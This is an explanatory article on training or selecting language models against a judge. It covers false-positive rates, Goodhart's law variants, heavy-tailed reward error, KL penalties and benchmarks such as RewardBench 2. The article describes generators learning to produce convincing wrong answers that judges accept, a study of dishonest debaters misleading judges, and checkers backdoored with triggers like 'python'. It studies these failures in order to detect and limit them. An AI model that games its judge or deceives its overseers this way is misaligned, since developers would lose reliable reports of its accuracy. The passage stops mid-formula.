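# Optimization against a judge and the production of convincing wrong answers

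## Judges, generators and why checking is often easier than doing

Optimization against a judge means training a language model, or selecting among its outputs, to score well with an evaluator. Most AI assistants have gone through some form of it. The model that produces the answers is the *generator* (research papers often call it the policy), and whatever scores or accepts them is the *judge*. A judge can be a person, a second language model with grading instructions, or a network trained only to score answers. The practice works because judges can usually tell better answers from worse ones. It goes wrong when the generator starts producing false answers that the judge accepts.

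Developers need a judge mainly for questions that have no answer key. When a competition mathematics problem has a numerical answer, a short program can compare the generator's final number with the reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe two problems that the Chinese company DeepSeek had with this method. A correct number can come from faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final number to compare. The team had mathematicians grade a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, trained a judge to reproduce those grades, and then trained a generator on the judge's grades.

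*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the older ways to grade tasks that have no answer key. Human experts read closely, but they are expensive, sometimes inconsistent, and too few for the volume of answers. Automatic metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text are fast but miss the finer points. A language model with a grading prompt falls somewhere between the two. It takes the answer and criteria and returns a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates.

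### When checking is easier, and when it isn't

All of this assumes that judging takes less skill or work than producing. Sudoku fits this assumption well. Solving a puzzle means trying digits and backing up after contradictions, while checking a filled grid only means confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 and that the starting digits are unchanged. A careful child who could never solve the puzzle can do this check and will catch any wrong grid, however clever the solver is.

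Nobody knows for certain whether finding a solution is harder than checking one in general. *The P vs NP problem*, an explainer on the mathematician Anthony Bonato's website, uses sudoku to introduce the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to verify is also easy to solve. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the difference provable for many problems of this type, but nobody has shown this.

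Many tasks, unlike sudoku, are at least as hard to check as to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one line, but testing it takes years. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program.

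Even for a single question, some wrong answers are harder to reject than others. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the capital of France, where "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". A judge that did well on a test full of obviously wrong answers may do badly on plausible ones, and training that rewards passing the check will remove the obviously wrong answers first.

A long argument about a text the judge has not read is much harder to check than a sudoku. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this situation at New York University in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens (word-pieces) each. The judge saw a question with two possible answers. An expert who had the story argued for one of them, the correct one half of the time, and could show short verbatim quotations. The judge could ask questions for as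 long as seemed worthwhile. Judges chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the expert argued for the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time.

The reason is that these sessions revealed only 5.8% of the story on average, so the judge could miss the sentence that would refute the expert's case. In 52% of the wrong judgments, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. The study had only 96 sessions and was designed as a worst case, with many of the experts drawn from the university's debate team. An assistant that answers in good faith should do less damage.

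### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. A judge then sorts the answers like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| All answers | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The judge's *discrimination*, also called Youden's index, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 70 percentage points. A judge that accepts every answer or decides by coin flip has a discrimination of zero.

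Discrimination matters for training because it equals the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a correct answer in the example earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Training that compares answers with each other can learn only from that difference of 0.7. Gupta and Joshi (2026) derive this in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

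If the generator's wrong answers become harder to spot and nothing else changes, the generator still gets 60 right and the judge still accepts 54 of those, but the judge now also accepts 28 of the 40 wrong ones. The false-positive rate rises from 20% to 70%, and discrimination drops to 20 points. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 87% (54 of 62) to 66% (54 of 82), barely better than the 60% a reader would get by accepting every answer. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate might well mistake its rise from 62% to 82% for progress, so researchers also track the judge–truth gap, which is the share accepted minus the share correct.

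In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions with known solutions. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the gap does not arise from the stronger model failing on a different set of questions. The stronger model's wrong solutions tended to be orderly and consistent, while weak models contradicted themselves. The judge and the stronger generator come from the same model family, which may exaggerate the gap, but nearly every judge in the study detected fewer errors when the generator was stronger. The drop came with greater skill alone, since nobody had optimized Qwen3-32B against Qwen2.5-72B.

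### How developers optimize against a judge

The simplest method leaves the generator unchanged. In *best-of-n* sampling, the developer draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to make arguments more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, standing in for the judge, picked the one it rated most convincing.

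Best-of-n can only return an answer that the generator wrote, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions for which at least one of the n answers is right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between this limit and the accuracy of the final choices. Davidson and colleagues use the same term for how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. A large gap therefore suggests a weak judge in the first paper but a strong one in the second.

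*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) changes the generator itself. People compare answers and mark which they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a *reward model*, a network that learns to give preferred answers higher numerical scores. The generator then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward model also learns the human raters' mistakes. Michael and colleagues argue that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach the generator to sound truthful whether or not it is.

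Developers usually put a brake on this training in the form of a penalty on *KL divergence*. KL divergence measures how far the optimized generator's output distribution $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, by averaging the log-ratio of new to old probability over the answers $y$ that the optimized generator gives to a prompt $x$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

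It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the generator concentrates on answers that it used to give rarely.

A developer can also skip the human ratings and let a language model hand out the rewards. The judge may simply rate each answer from 1 to 10, or it may work through a checklist, in which case the result is a *rubric reward*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, with a reference answer to guide it. In one version a judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

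$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one would earn 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

In their best variant, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single overall rating. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this variant beat training on plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. However, GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the test, so some of that gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the gain was 7%. Rubrics can also be useful where an answer key exists. The survey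 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from pairs of answers in which a judge, human or machine, has preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$, and adjusts the generator so as to increase

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}$$

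DPO trains a generator to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where both started. How much an answer's probability has grown since the start of training serves as its score, so the trained generator is also an implicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model of this type can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones while its probability of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor. A model that almost never solved a problem before training may therefore still almost never solve it afterwards, even if it has become a sound judge of others' solutions.

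### Luck, junk and convincing wrong answers

A wrong answer can get past a judge for quite different reasons, and a false-positive rate lumps them together.

A judge accepts some answers by chance, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or a language model gives two different verdicts on the same text. This *random judge error* doesn't depend on the answer's content, so a generator cannot learn to cause it, and asking the judge again helps. If every verdict of the judge in the table were an independent draw, requiring three acceptances in a row would cut the expected number of wrong answers accepted from 8 to about 0.3, but would also reject about ten more correct answers.

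*Degenerate outputs* get the judge's approval without answering anything. Gupta and Joshi report language-model judges that approve near-empty responses, even a single punctuation mark. Asking the judge again helps little, because the flaw is in the judge and the same input will tend to trigger it each time. But a person who reads a handful of the outputs will notice at once that something is wrong.

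A *convincing wrong answer* is a real attempt at the question that is incorrect but that the judge accepts as correct. It might be a proof with one unjustified step in the middle, or a reading of a story that leaves out the paragraph refuting it. Skimming a sample won't reveal the error; someone has to know the right answer or work it out. Repeated checks can also miss it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of checks in which each wrong answer has its own probability of being accepted. When that probability is close to 1, another check by the same judge, or by one with the same blind spots, will rarely catch the answer. A judge that is excellent at catching random mistakes can therefore still be poor at catching the ones its own generator tends to make.

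Gupta and Joshi read the literature as showing that the kinds of error a judge makes matter more than its total error rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, whereas wrong acceptances that the generator can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the model family, because training can only amplify an error that it can reproduce.

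A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones is clearly useful on the outputs used to measure those rates. But selecting outputs with the judge, or training the generator against it, changes the outputs, so the rates may no longer hold. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, gives some reason to expect the judge to become less useful. Evidence is needed to determine how much of its advantage survives, and whether junk or convincing wrong answers account for most of the loss.

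## Why selection by a judge lowers that judge's accuracy

A generator might answer a hard question correctly 2% of the time, make obvious errors 93% of the time, and give convincing wrong answers the remaining 5%. A judge that rejects every obvious error and accepts everything else gives the right verdict on 95% of a random sample. It accepts all of the correct answers and only about 5% of the wrong ones (5 in 98), so it is an excellent judge by any ordinary test.

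Now suppose a developer draws 64 answers and keeps one that the judge accepts. All 64 are obvious errors with probability $0.93^{64}\approx 0.0096$, so an acceptable answer exists 99% of the time. But the accepted answers are a mix of two parts correct to five parts convincing error. If the judge scores them all alike and the developer picks among them at random, the chosen answer is correct with probability

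$$(1-0.93^{64})\times\frac{2}{2+5}\approx 0.283$$

The judge's verdict on the chosen answer is right in those 28.3% of cases and in the 1% of cases where the developer has only obvious errors to choose from and the judge rejects the one chosen. The judge's accuracy is therefore 29.3%, down from 95%.

Selection lowers the judge's accuracy without changing the judge. Of its original 95 points of accuracy, 93 came from rejecting obvious errors, and selection has removed nearly all of those errors. The judge is left with correct answers and convincing wrong ones, which it cannot tell apart. Selection is still worth doing because it raises the chance that the answer is right from 2% to 28%. But the judge's approval of the chosen answer now carries almost no information, because its false-positive rate on chosen answers is 98.7% and its discrimination has dropped from 95 points to just over 1.

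The judge's accuracy falls further if convincing errors score higher than correct answers, which could easily happen if the judge rewards confidence or polish. A correct answer then wins only when the $n$ draws include at least one correct answer and no convincing error, which has probability $0.95^n-0.93^n$.

| Answers drawn | Judge accepts the chosen answer | Correct, if accepted answers tie | Correct, if convincing errors score higher |
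|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 69% | 19.6% | 12.7% |
| 64 | 99% | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

In the last column, the first few draws help because they get rid of obvious errors. After about 16 draws, further sampling mostly produces convincing errors that the judge ranks above the correct answer. The acceptance rate keeps rising even after accuracy starts to fall. This is overoptimization, and a judge with 95% accuracy and a slightly wrong ranking at the top is enough to cause it.

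If the judge instead scores correct answers a little higher than convincing errors, best-of-64 returns a correct answer whenever the draw contains one, which happens 73% of the time. All three judges have the same 95% accuracy on raw samples if they accept the same answers. They differ only in how they order the top 7%, and a test on ordinary outputs includes few of those answers.

The example describes a single hard question and assumes that draws are independent and that answers divide cleanly into three kinds. On an easier question, where 60% of the answers were correct and 5% were convincing errors, the tied version would level off at 60 in 65, or about 92%. Selection lowers accuracy mainly on questions where convincing errors outnumber correct answers.

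Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a similar effect on real programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running them, while hidden tests determined which programs worked. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the program selected from all 16. Selection raised the pass rate only from 27%, the rate for a program chosen at random, to 29%. When the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the difference after selection was still 38 points.

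### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

The economist Charles Goodhart put forward a version of Goodhart's law in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can affect a judge.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. If a score is quality plus noise, the answers with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. In the tied version of the example, selection likewise picks up the judge's mistakes along with the correct answers, but the chosen answer is still better than a random one.

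In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes answers into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. This can happen because the judge learned too simple a rule. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer was better. The model learns that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in its training data. The relationship itself can also change beyond some point, as when wind exceeds a gauge's range and the gauge reads too low. The version of the example in which convincing errors score higher is extremal, because a higher score indicates a better answer over most of the range but a worse one at the very top.

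*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply, with no sign of the change in ordinary outputs.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers are often long, so a judge may learn to favour length, but padding an answer adds no information. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an intervention. Best-of-n only selects among existing answers, so it cannot cause the effect under that definition, but a generator that learns to pad can. Gao and colleagues also apply the label to selection, and expect the effect to look much like the regressional kind in their data.

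*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. The equivalent for a judge would be a generator that learns how the judge grades and uses that knowledge for another purpose. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not extend to more capable systems.

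The labels overlap in practice. A generator rewarded for acceptance resembles the cobra breeders even if it has no aims, and the errors it finds may well be extremal. The shape of the judge's error matters more than the label for predicting what selection will do.

### Independent normal error reduces the gain

The regressional case has an exact solution if quality $Q$ and error $E$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Let the score be $S=Q+E$, with all three measured from their means. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of quality and score is just the variance of quality. Define

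$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

and consider the remainder $Q-bS$. Its covariance with the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)-b\,[\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)]=0$$

For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the score therefore reveals nothing about the remainder, which still averages zero, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=b\,s=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

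If quality and error vary equally, $b$ is one half. The best of 64 normal draws lies on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is then about 3.3 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Half of that, about 1.7, is real quality, and the other half is the judge's error. A perfect judge would have found an answer at 2.3. The noisy judge therefore still achieves roughly 70% of the possible gain in quality, but its score overstates the gain by a factor of two.

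The expected quality $bs$ rises with $s$, so under these assumptions more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and show that it also holds approximately when quality is normally distributed and the error stays within a narrow range, whatever its distribution. But in their experiments the gold-standard score eventually fell as the proxy score rose, which this formula rules out. They concluded that their reward models must have had errors of some other kind, and mainly suspected extremal ones.

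Multiplying every score by $b$ would correct the overestimate but would not change which answer ranks first. The developer must also estimate $b$ from answers like the ones the judge is choosing among, because estimating it from ordinary outputs assumes that the judge's errors stay the same size on optimized ones.

### Heavy-tailed error can remove the gain altogether

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Extreme values are then uncommon but do occur, as with stock-market returns. A judge with heavy-tailed error will occasionally give an ordinary answer an enormous score.

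Suppose, for example, that half of the answers have quality 0 and half have quality 10. Each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error that is always at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. The developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold.

With a threshold of 11, every good answer passes, while a poor one needs an error above 11, which has probability 1 in 121. Over 99% of the answers that pass are good, and their average quality is 9.9. At a threshold of 20, good answers pass with probability 1 in 100 and poor ones with probability 1 in 400, so the average drops to 8.0. It falls to 5.5 at a threshold of 100 and to 5.05 at 1,000, which is almost the same as the 5.0 expected from an answer picked at random. The 10-point difference in quality matters very little when both good and poor answers need an error of roughly 1,000 to pass.

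Normal error has the opposite effect. If its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 5, a good answer needs an error of at least two standard deviations to reach 20, and a poor one needs at least four, which is about 700 times rarer. The good answer's advantage grows as the threshold rises.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent of quality, meets a technical condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then average quality among answers above a threshold returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than every exponential, average quality grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang,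 2024) also ties the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing does harm, from a weak form, in which it is merely useless, as it is when average quality returns to its starting value.

A KL penalty, the usual way to limit how far training changes a generator, does not prevent this. In the example, errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers. Suppose training makes them occur once in a thousand. Their average error is 20,000, so the average score rises by 20 points, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), compared with 3.2 nats for best-of-64 sampling. The other 999 answers in every thousand are unchanged, and so is average quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, a generator can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence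 arbitrarily close to zero, though training may not find such a generator.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that looked roughly normal to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found none high enough to matter, although it could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings. A judge that only accepts or rejects, or gives marks from 1 to 10, cannot have a heavy-tailed error.

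So heavy tails probably don't explain most of the failures seen so far. Kwa and colleagues suspect the independence assumption instead. They describe a judge that makes no mistakes on very good or very bad answers, but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers that the judge overrates, because excellent answers are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, the overall average. It should be 1, the top of the mediocre band, because the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to reach a high score. Either way, quality stops rising as selection gets stronger. The 2/93/5 example breaks the independence assumption more crudely, because its judge errs only on wrong answers.

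### The gap identity and its ceiling

For accept-or-reject judges there is a relation that needs no assumption about the shape of the error. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so it accepts

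$$p=a(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

of all answers. Subtracting $a$ gives the judge–truth gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

FPR cannot exceed 1 and FNR cannot be negative, so the gap is at most $1-a$. In the 2/93/5 example, the gap on raw samples is $0.98\times 0.051$, or 5 points. After best-of-64 selection, it is $0.717\times 0.987$, or 71 points, just below the maximum of 72.

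Zhou derives this identity to explain why some models are much more exposed than others. When a model with a starting accuracy of 21% in school mathematics trained on its own verdicts, the gap reached 73.5 points out of a possible 79. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points out of a possible 16. On a test of factual questions, the gap was slightly negative, which happens when wrongly rejected answers outnumber wrongly accepted ones.

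The bound is falsifiable, as Zhou claims, only if it uses the judge's accuracy from before training. If accuracy is measured on the same answers as the acceptance rate, the bound follows from arithmetic and no experiment could contradict it. Zhou's comparisons use the accuracy from before training, which assumes that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. If accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the gap could reach 50 points, well above the 20 that the starting accuracy would suggest.

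A low ceiling also doesn't show that the judge can catch wrong answers, because the identity only limits how many it can accept in total. If a generator is right 95% of the time and the judge accepts everything, the gap is only 5 points, but every wrong answer gets through.

### When random errors only slow training

Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose the judge has discrimination $J$ and makes random errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a fraction $a$ of the answers are correct, the average reward is $\mathrm{FPR}+aJ$. A correct answer earns $\mathrm{FPR}+J$ on average, which is $(1-a)J$ above the group average, and a wrong answer earns $\mathrm{FPR}$ on average, which is $aJ$ below it.

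A perfect judge would produce margins of $1-a$ and $a$. Random errors only multiply these margins by $J$, because the false-positive rate cancels out. Training with $J=0.7$ still goes in the right direction, but more slowly. At $J=0$ the judge provides no training signal, and below zero the generator learns to produce wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues reached the same three outcomes in a theoretical analysis and confirmed them in code-generation experiments.

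Generators can learn well despite many random errors in their rewards. In an experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowered $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct.

However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4. Judges with the same $J$ can also do different amounts of harm. At $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' generator scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean judge. And if the training budget is fixed, training can end before a delayed generator catches up.

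A KL penalty can also limit how much training improves the generator's accuracy. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If 2% of answers are correct at the start and $\beta=0.2$, a perfect judge ($J=1$) would raise that share to 75%, while a judge with $J=0.5$ would raise it to only 20%, however long training continued.

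The derivation fails when the judge's errors depend on something in the answer that the generator can learn to produce. Suppose a second judge also accepts 5 in 98 wrong answers, like the judge in the 2/93/5 example, but picks them at random each time. Both judges have a $J$ of about 0.95. Best-of-64 chooses a right answer 28% of the time with either judge, because both accept the same mix of right and wrong answers. If each judge evaluated its chosen answer again, the random judge would be correct 96% of the time and the original judge 29%.

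Training uses many fresh verdicts, so the two judges lead to very different results. Assume for simplicity that training changes an answer's probability only according to its average reward. Against the random judge, correct answers earn more than any wrong answer, and with enough steps and no penalty the generator approaches 100% correct. Against the original judge, correct answers and convincing errors earn the same reward. Both become more common, but the ratio of correct answers to convincing errors stays at two to five, so accuracy stops at 29%. If convincing errors instead earn 1 and correct answers 0.9, the generator ends up producing only convincing errors, even though correct answers initially earn 0.85 more than wrong ones on average. This happens because $J$ is an average over the wrong answers the generator currently gives, and training changes which wrong answers it gives.

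Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it rewarded wrong answers containing a trigger. With "python" as the trigger, the generator ended up with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The generator did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger brought and how often the generator already produced it.

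Some flaws therefore stay harmless even though they follow a pattern. In another study from the survey, incomplete program tests let some wrong programs through and inflated the training reward. The generator did not learn to produce more of those programs over 800 training steps, and its accuracy on held-out tests was unaffected.

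## How a judge's reliability under optimization is measured

Developers usually test a judge before they train anything against it. They take a fixed set of questions, each with better and worse answers, and count how often the judge prefers the better one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for reward models. Most of its 1,865 questions come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, mainly from a pool of 20 language models. A reward model earns a point if it scores the correct answer highest. Guessing would earn 25%, and the best reward model in the paper's comparison earned 84%.

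A score like this measures how well the judge sorts answers like those in the test. It takes minutes to compute and will reveal, for example, that a judge is poor at mathematics. But, as in the 2/93/5 example, it can't show how the judge will treat the answers that selection or later training favours.

The source of the wrong answers also matters. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues took some wrong answers from models answering normally and some from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble with the natural errors. The team also had GPT-4o and Claude check the answers and discarded the roughly 30% on which the two disagreed. That keeps the labels clean, but it probably removes many of the most convincing wrong answers.

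### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same generator, an early training stage of the open model Tülu 3 8B. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices across seven sets of tasks was 0.87.

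They then trained that generator against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. The generator scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with the generator's lineage and similar training prompts | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on reversed preferences | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
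| 2 with the same lineage but different training prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results. But among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the generator, and the three reward models with the highest scores barely improved it. The published figures give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences. The negative correlation mostly reflects the mismatched models and doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, but it shows how much the result depends on which reward models a study includes.

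In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one base model against several reward models. They then measured the resulting models by human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results in the human votes. Frick and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark, but their finding is consistent with the PPO runs.

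Part of the explanation is that best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, while training also uses the distances between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the *reward variance*, which is how widely a reward model $r$ spreads its scores over the answers that the generator $\pi$ currently gives to a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

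A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly identical scores to the answers the model being trained is likely to produce. The training signal is then very weak. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.

The experiment trained a small generator, Pythia-2.8B, against six reward models and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Five of the six came from ordinary training on different data. The sixth was the gold standard with its scores squeezed together, which kept its ranking perfect but made its variance low. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement on the gold standard had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own answers, and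 −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset of other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The team tested only six reward models and built one of them to make the point. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the generator's own answers fall together, so only the sixth separates them. Accuracy on other models' answers, however, was lowest for the ordinary reward model with the highest variance and highest for the one with the lowest variance, so a conventional benchmark would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

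Other evidence suggests that accuracy is only a coarse guide. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the generator worse and judges with 92% or more improved it. In another study, a verifier that was much more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained generator by only 0.8 points.

These results provide little evidence about overoptimization. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline, and Razin and colleagues' correlations cover only the first pass. A benchmark could predict both outcomes well without showing which judge a generator will eventually learn to exploit.

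### Following the judge through training and selection

The most direct alternative is to compute the judge–truth gap at regular training steps $t$ as $G_t=p_t-a_t$, the share of answers accepted minus the share correct. This requires the same test questions at every step and an answer key not used in training. A growing gap means the judge increasingly overrates the generator, but the cause can be harmless. If 60% of answers are correct and the judge stops rejecting a tenth of those correct answers, the gap grows by 6 points even though the judge accepts no additional wrong answers.

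The false-positive rate isolates the more worrying cause. To track it, the developer saves a copy of the judge before training starts and computes $\mathrm{FPR}_t$, the share of wrong answers at step $t$ that this copy accepts. The saved copy is needed because some methods also train the judge. In Zhou's self-training experiments, one model both wrote and judged the answers, so the acceptance rate could have risen just because the model became a more lenient judge. Since the saved copy doesn't change, any rise in $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ must come from changes in the answers.

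The rise may still not mean that the generator has become more persuasive. If training teaches it to solve the easy questions, the remaining wrong answers are about harder ones, where the judge might have done badly anyway. Comparing only the questions that the generator gets wrong at both steps removes this problem. The problem matters little in Zhou's experiments, because the number of wrong answers barely changed. The developer should also track how many correct answers the saved judge accepts, since its discrimination falls only if its acceptance rate rises more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

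For best-of-n, the developer measures acceptance and accuracy on the chosen answer, so the gap $G(n)$ depends on the number of draws instead of the training step. In the 2/93/5 example, it grows from 5 points for a single draw to 96 points for best-of-64 if convincing errors score highest. Measuring it requires an answer key but no training. A developer can draw $N$ answers per question once, sort them from the lowest judge score to the highest, and compute the accuracy for every smaller $n$ as

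$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i$$

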